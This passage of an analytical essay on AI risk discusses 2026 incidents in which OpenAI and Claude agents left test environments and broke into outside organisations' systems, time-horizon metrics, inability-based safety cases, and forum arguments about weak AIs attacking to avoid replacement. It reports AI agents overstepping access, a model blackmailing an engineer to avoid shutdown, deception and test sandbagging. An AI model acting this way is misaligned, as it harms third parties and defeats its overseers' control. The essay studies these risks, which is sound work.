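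In one scenario of this kind, AI systems slightly better than people at some scientific work cooperate with human sympathisers on a biological weapon. They make slow progress and leave plenty of evidence, some of it in public. A competent government would catch them. But the AI systems don't have to outwit a watchful government, because the people who notice have no authority and those in charge are busy with other matters or have accepted assurances that the danger is exaggerated.

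This scenario still needs an AI with considerable scientific ability, so it isn't a case of a stupid machine killing everyone. It mainly assumes that human failures will persist right up to the end. But widespread incompetence could also halt AI development before AI became that dangerous. If bad code, scams and worthless machine-written research made the internet nearly unusable, companies might no longer be able to make advanced chips or train new models. That would be a disaster, but many people would survive it, and very little AI would still work.

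Some of those who expect incompetence hope that a severe near miss will make organisations more careful. Knight's history is a reason to doubt this, because the company had a near miss ten months before its collapse. After a weekend disaster drill in October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, the company changed that system and added a checklist item, but didn't consider more broadly whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

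People sometimes avoid this mistake. Bundy credits the scientists who objected to Reagan's automated missile shield with winning the argument, even though they could cite only some false alarms and no disaster. But they had years to make their case, and no company was earning money from the shield in the meantime.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test they were taking. The incident involved around 700 agents. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their capabilities.

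Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Scientific American reported that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. OpenAI later found that its models had also used a few accounts on other services without permission.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude gained access to the real systems of a total of three outside organisations. In the most serious incident, it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest incident was in April. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

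Both companies tightened their controls and arranged outside reviews. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved and accepted slower research while it made repairs. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company later paused some training, and that reassigned teams had to meet security requirements before returning to their usual work. Neither company has stopped developing more capable models.

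European regulators got involved in the autumn. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first test of how the European Union enforces its AI law. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

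The Anthropic incidents fit Bundy's diagnosis surprisingly well, even though these models are nothing like Deep Blue. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. One model, which was skilled enough to get into a security company's systems, worked out early on that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the setting was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026 and it wrongly believed that this wasn't the real year.

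Human error was only part of the explanation. An older model continued after it identified its target as a real company, while the newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it later concluded that they also involved two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

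The incidents also expose a weakness in Lee's plan. He wants to keep critical systems disconnected from the internet, but Anthropic and its partner believed their tests were disconnected, and for months neither noticed the mistake. OpenAI's case is worse for the plan because its models got out by themselves, though OpenAI hadn't given them direct internet access even by accident. Outside researchers told Scientific American that OpenAI's precautions looked inadequate, though one acknowledged not knowing the details. Better isolation would probably help, but a system that is good at getting past barriers can acquire power that nobody meant to give it.

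### Is the threat the machine or the people?

Knight gave its router the ability and the opportunity to do harm by connecting it to the market and letting it trade with the company's money. The leftover code added the tendency, the third condition for a threat. The same fault would have harmed nobody on a computer with no connection to the market. The threat therefore came from the combination of the faulty router and its authority to trade, and Knight could have removed it by correcting the code or limiting that authority.

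A machine can be the threat even when a person is to blame. If someone lets a pet tiger loose in a school playground, the tiger is the threat to the children and the owner is responsible. The SEC likewise penalised Knight for its poor controls, noting that a simple second check of the technician's work could have prevented the event. Blaming the software instead would have left the company free to connect the next faulty program in the same way.

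The machine contributes more to the threat as it becomes more capable. Knight's router could use only the access it had, while OpenAI's models gained access beyond what the company had given them. OpenAI is still responsible for building and testing the models, but the power people handed over explains less of what happened than it did at Knight.

It is also harder to say who handed over the power when many people each hand over a little. A hospital automates its scheduling, a port its cranes and a ministry its payments, each for good reasons. The country could end up depending on systems it can't switch off, even though nobody decided that it should.

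## How long limited ability keeps people safe

The tiger comparison assumes that AI is less intelligent than humans, but by late 2026 that is true only for some tasks. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

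Similar models are still clumsy at controlling a robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes.

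This weakness may not last. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot software, tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks, that share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year and then to 43 percent in three months. General language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

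AI is uneven at mental work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents do its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model).

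Much of this unevenness comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checking is usually possible. Judgement is harder to train. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models have come close, though, with designs METR rates "borderline above the bar".

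So Smith's claim that people arguably already live beside something more intelligent holds for mathematics, but not for physical tasks such as carrying a tray across a kitchen. But an AI's weaknesses don't necessarily make it safer. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were only text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. A small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A more capable model would probably have been safer in that situation.

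Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had, which is harder to blame on lack of ability. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't show how often robots would behave this way in real homes.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR measures AI ability by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and then runs the model six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

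$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $P$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

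When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would now be about seven hours. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours (more than three working days) on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

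Forecasters have struggled to predict this trend, but their errors have not always been underestimates. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure comes from different tasks, but it suggests that her original forecast was close.

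How fast the horizons grow is more certain than how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

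Multiplying the length of tasks AI can complete by the same factor may be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that getting from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than getting from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

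The more important limitation is that METR's main set consists mostly of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions. The people it timed knew little about each project beforehand, like new employees. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and says that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from real work to gauge the size of this difference. He compared internal OpenAI and Google figures for the length of tasks their models complete 80 percent of the time with estimates for the same models based on METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Still, OpenAI's agents completed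 slightly less than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't describe their ordinary work.

This is less reassuring when the person using the AI doesn't need it to be reliable. If $b$ were 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. A company couldn't trust such a model with its accounts, but an attacker can do harm even if half the attempts fail. An attacker can also choose the kind of task the AI does best, and breaking into computers is much closer to METR's tests than running an office is.

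### The inability argument

AI developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it can't cause the harm in question, whatever it is inclined to do. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*, a paper on how developers could justify the claim that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A newborn tiger cub is safe for the same reason, so its owner doesn't need to know its temperament. The other arguments in the paper are harder to make because they rely on measures that keep a capable system under control, evidence that it is trustworthy, or the judgement of other AIs that are credible.

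The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability can fail if testers miss that ability. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 30 of its trials. Its chance of success on each try could still be as high as 9.5 percent, since a model with that chance would fail 30 times in a row about once in 20. At that rate, it would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Testers may also miss an ability because the model detects the test and performs below its ability.

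More thorough tests are possible but expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon today would grow past 32 hours within about a month.

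Tools can also give a model dangerous abilities without any change to the model itself. A language model that can only write text can't bring a toddler a knife, but it could if someone connected it to a robot. Testing the model alone therefore gives little information about what it could do with a laboratory, a bank account or a human assistant.

The most predictable problem is that later models will be more capable. The owner of a tiger cub can rely on its small size for only a few months. Similarly, an argument that an AI is safe because it isn't able to cause harm goes out of date as models improve.

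METR's review of Anthropic shows how much currently depends on this kind of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of 15 July, including one used only internally. It judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, and one of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also listed ways this could be wrong, such as the models having stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believed, or their abilities changing suddenly as the company made them larger.

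In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

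The review was fairly light, since METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but didn't remove anything. The delay matters more, because the evidence doesn't cover newer models, though the verdict may still be correct for them. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they grew by about 85 percent between 15 July and the review's publication on 20 October. By early December they would have been about two and a half times as long as in July.

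A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If people are safe mainly because AI is limited, better safeguards have to be ready before the limits disappear, and AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time to prepare them.

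### Which comes first, dangerous AI or superintelligence?

Limited ability would protect people very well if AI couldn't do serious harm until it was far more intelligent than they are. The forum user yrimon argues in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* that the harm could come earlier. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work.)

The argument depends on AI being able to break its makers' rules and get away with it before it can build a more capable successor that shares its goals. The second ability comes later because it requires at least a partial solution to the alignment problem. In the period between, a stronger AI threatens an AI with its own goals as much as it threatens people, since it would replace that AI and pursue something else. The weaker AI might therefore try to stop its replacement, even with little hope of success. In yrimon's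 example, one version of GPT tries to get all its users to ask their politicians to block the next version. A commenter imagines something much worse, in which an AI uses faked video to persuade a Russian missile crew to fire.

A poor chance of success might not deter such an AI. Like Russell's coffee robot, it does better to attack whenever the attack is less likely to fail than its makers are to stop it if it doesn't attack. If they are certain to replace it, any chance of success makes attacking worthwhile.

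Another version of the argument starts from evolution. Humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a technological civilization, because the first species capable of building one did so. Likewise, the first AI able to destroy humanity might be only just able to. But AI companies take much larger steps than evolution does. One critic points out that nobody trained a model 90 percent as big as GPT-3 before GPT-3. The first AI able to destroy humanity might therefore be much more capable than it would need to be.

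The same critic compares AI to a uranium pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if each causes fewer than one. Piles below this threshold give out too little radiation to kill, while piles above it quickly give out a lot, so the first pile that could give out a lethal dose could also give out many times that dose.

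Applied to AI, this argument has three premises:

- Making an AI slightly better takes about as much ability as a good AI researcher has.
- Destroying humanity takes more ability than that, for example because it requires inventing new technology.
- An AI can improve itself much faster than it can carry out an attack.

If all three are true, an AI able to destroy humanity could already have made itself far more intelligent. The stage at which AI is dangerous but weak would be short or wouldn't happen. The critic accepts that a less capable AI could crash a stock market or make many planes dive at once. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about extinction, and the uranium argument doesn't show that people are safe from smaller disasters.

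### Testing the premises

Events in 2026 support the first premise and fit the second. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). But AI seems to have become useful for improving AI before it became able to destroy humanity.

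The second premise looks weaker if people supply some of the ability. An AI doesn't have to invent weapons if it already controls some, or do everything itself if it has human accomplices. But RAND's study of extinction suggests that killing everyone would take much more than a single weapon, so the premise is fairly strong for extinction, though weak for a catastrophe that falls short of it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement $r$ times as large. If $r$ is less than 1, the total improvement is

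$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - r}$$

times the original one. With $r$ at 0.5, AI's contribution doubles the gain, and with $r$ at 0.9 it multiplies the gain by ten. Only when $r$ reaches 1 does the total grow without limit. AI can therefore speed up its own development a great deal without a runaway process.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. Better AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first stage but changed his mind less about the second, because experiments need chips and extra thinking can't fully replace them. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but far from inevitable.

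The chain reaction in a uranium pile can grow slowly even after it passes the point where it sustains itself. In the first pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, the reaction took about two minutes to double, and Fermi shut it down within five minutes. A small share of the neutrons arrive late, which slows the reaction and gives people time to respond. Building chips and training new models also take time, which could slow the growth of AI in the same way.

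Suppose AI could cause a disaster once its time horizon reached a certain length, and could escape human control for good at ten times that length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the dangerous but weak stage between those two points would last about a year. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would last almost two. Fast progress can therefore shorten the stage without eliminating it. These figures are rough, because nobody knows the real thresholds or whether task length is the right way to measure them.

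The uranium side also argues that a sensible AI would wait. An AI with a 99 percent chance of destroying humanity today might raise that to 99.9999 percent with another week of self-improvement. But if there is more than about a 1 percent chance that its makers will replace it that week, its odds are better if it attacks at once. Frequent new releases would therefore make yrimon's order of events more likely, provided the AI cares about being replaced.

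An AI may have little reason to fear its successor. Yrimon distinguishes an AI that pursues a goal within one conversation from an AI whose copies all pursue the same goal across many conversations. Only the second kind has much reason to fear its successor, and yrimon sees no particular reason to expect it soon. The alternative is a "weak willed" genius that goes along with whatever its current user wants, and people could use some copies of it to guard against others. Vaid's agents, which behaved differently depending on what they had seen, were closer to this. The model that blackmailed an engineer to avoid being switched off is evidence against yrimon's view, although the test was staged.

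A commenter on yrimon's post also doubts that an AI would put off improving itself until it could preserve its goals. An assistant trained to complete individual tasks might simply do the work, possibly very fast. Then the desperate attacks would never happen, but superintelligence could arrive sooner.

There seems to be a stage when AI is weak but can still endanger people through accidents, misuse and perhaps catastrophes. Some of those dangers are already here. The uranium argument is stronger for extinction, though it doesn't prove that AI at this stage couldn't cause it.

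### Failed attacks as warnings

A weak AI that attacked and failed would at least show people the danger. One forum essay argues that such failures are likely because the worst-informed attacker goes first. Suppose 1,000 hostile AIs are secretly preparing to take over the world. Each needs ten years to prepare but has to estimate that time for itself. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. Although most of the AIs are roughly right, the one with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after less than four years.

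The essay runs the simulation with other assumptions too:

| Simulated AIs | Preparation actually needed | First attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at once | 10 years | Typically after about 3.8 years, far too early |
| 10 at once | 10 years | Typically after about 7.5 years, still too early |
| Released over five years | Falls from 10 years to 1 | Median of 1.7 years, about 7.6 years too early |
| Released over 50 years | Falls from 100 years to 1 | By a later AI that is ready |

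If $n$ AIs are each equally likely to guess too low or too high, the chance that none attacks early is $1/2^n$, which is 12.5 percent for three AIs and about 0.1 percent for ten. This assumes that their errors are independent, so the number of different models matters more than the number of copies. A cautious AI could also wait until it was nearly certain of winning, though according to the essay, probably not every AI would be so patient.

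In the last and least comforting simulation, early AIs also overestimated their chances, but even their optimistic plans took so long that better AIs overtook them. The essay describes this outcome as unlikely. It becomes more plausible if AI improves very quickly, because an early AI that thinks it needs three years to prepare may be overtaken before it can try and fail. If preparation time halved every 3.6 months, which is how long task horizons now take to double, it would fall from ten years to one in about 12 months. There is no good reason to expect preparation time and task horizons to change at the same rate, but rapid progress makes early failures a less reliable source of warnings.

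Warnings can come from criminals using AI or from mistakes by well-meaning AI, as well as from hostile AI. Far more people want to rob a bank than to rule the world, and robbing a bank is easier, so criminals should succeed with AI long before a would-be world dictator does. As for mistakes, a military drone might mistake a paintball club for soldiers, or a delivery system might send a smallpox sample to the wrong laboratory.

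According to the essay, people would react strongly to an AI that kills. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident, despite its fairly low death toll, held back nuclear power. Both were sudden and visible, and people agreed on what had happened, but an AI failure could be much easier to dismiss.

The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were a mild test. They got attention in Washington, where METR's president testified at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But some of the affected organisations didn't notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them. When only the company that built an AI can see the evidence of a failure, the public gets a warning only if the company looks for that evidence and discloses it.

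A feeble attack can also mislead people. If they see an AI try something dangerous and fail absurdly, they may conclude that AI is harmless. They may also blame the failure on an ordinary bug or a badly designed test, sometimes correctly. If the next few failures are equally harmless, people will get used to them.

Even people who take a warning seriously may respond in a way that increases the danger. A government that sees AI topple a neighbouring government might want the same weapon. One forum commenter points out that Elon Musk became worried about AI after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and then helped found OpenAI, which may have brought advanced AI closer. Developers could also make the mistake of retraining a model after each failed attack until the attacks stopped. Yrimon warns that training may teach an AI to behave well only when someone is watching, in which case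 the attacks would stop but the AI would still be dangerous.
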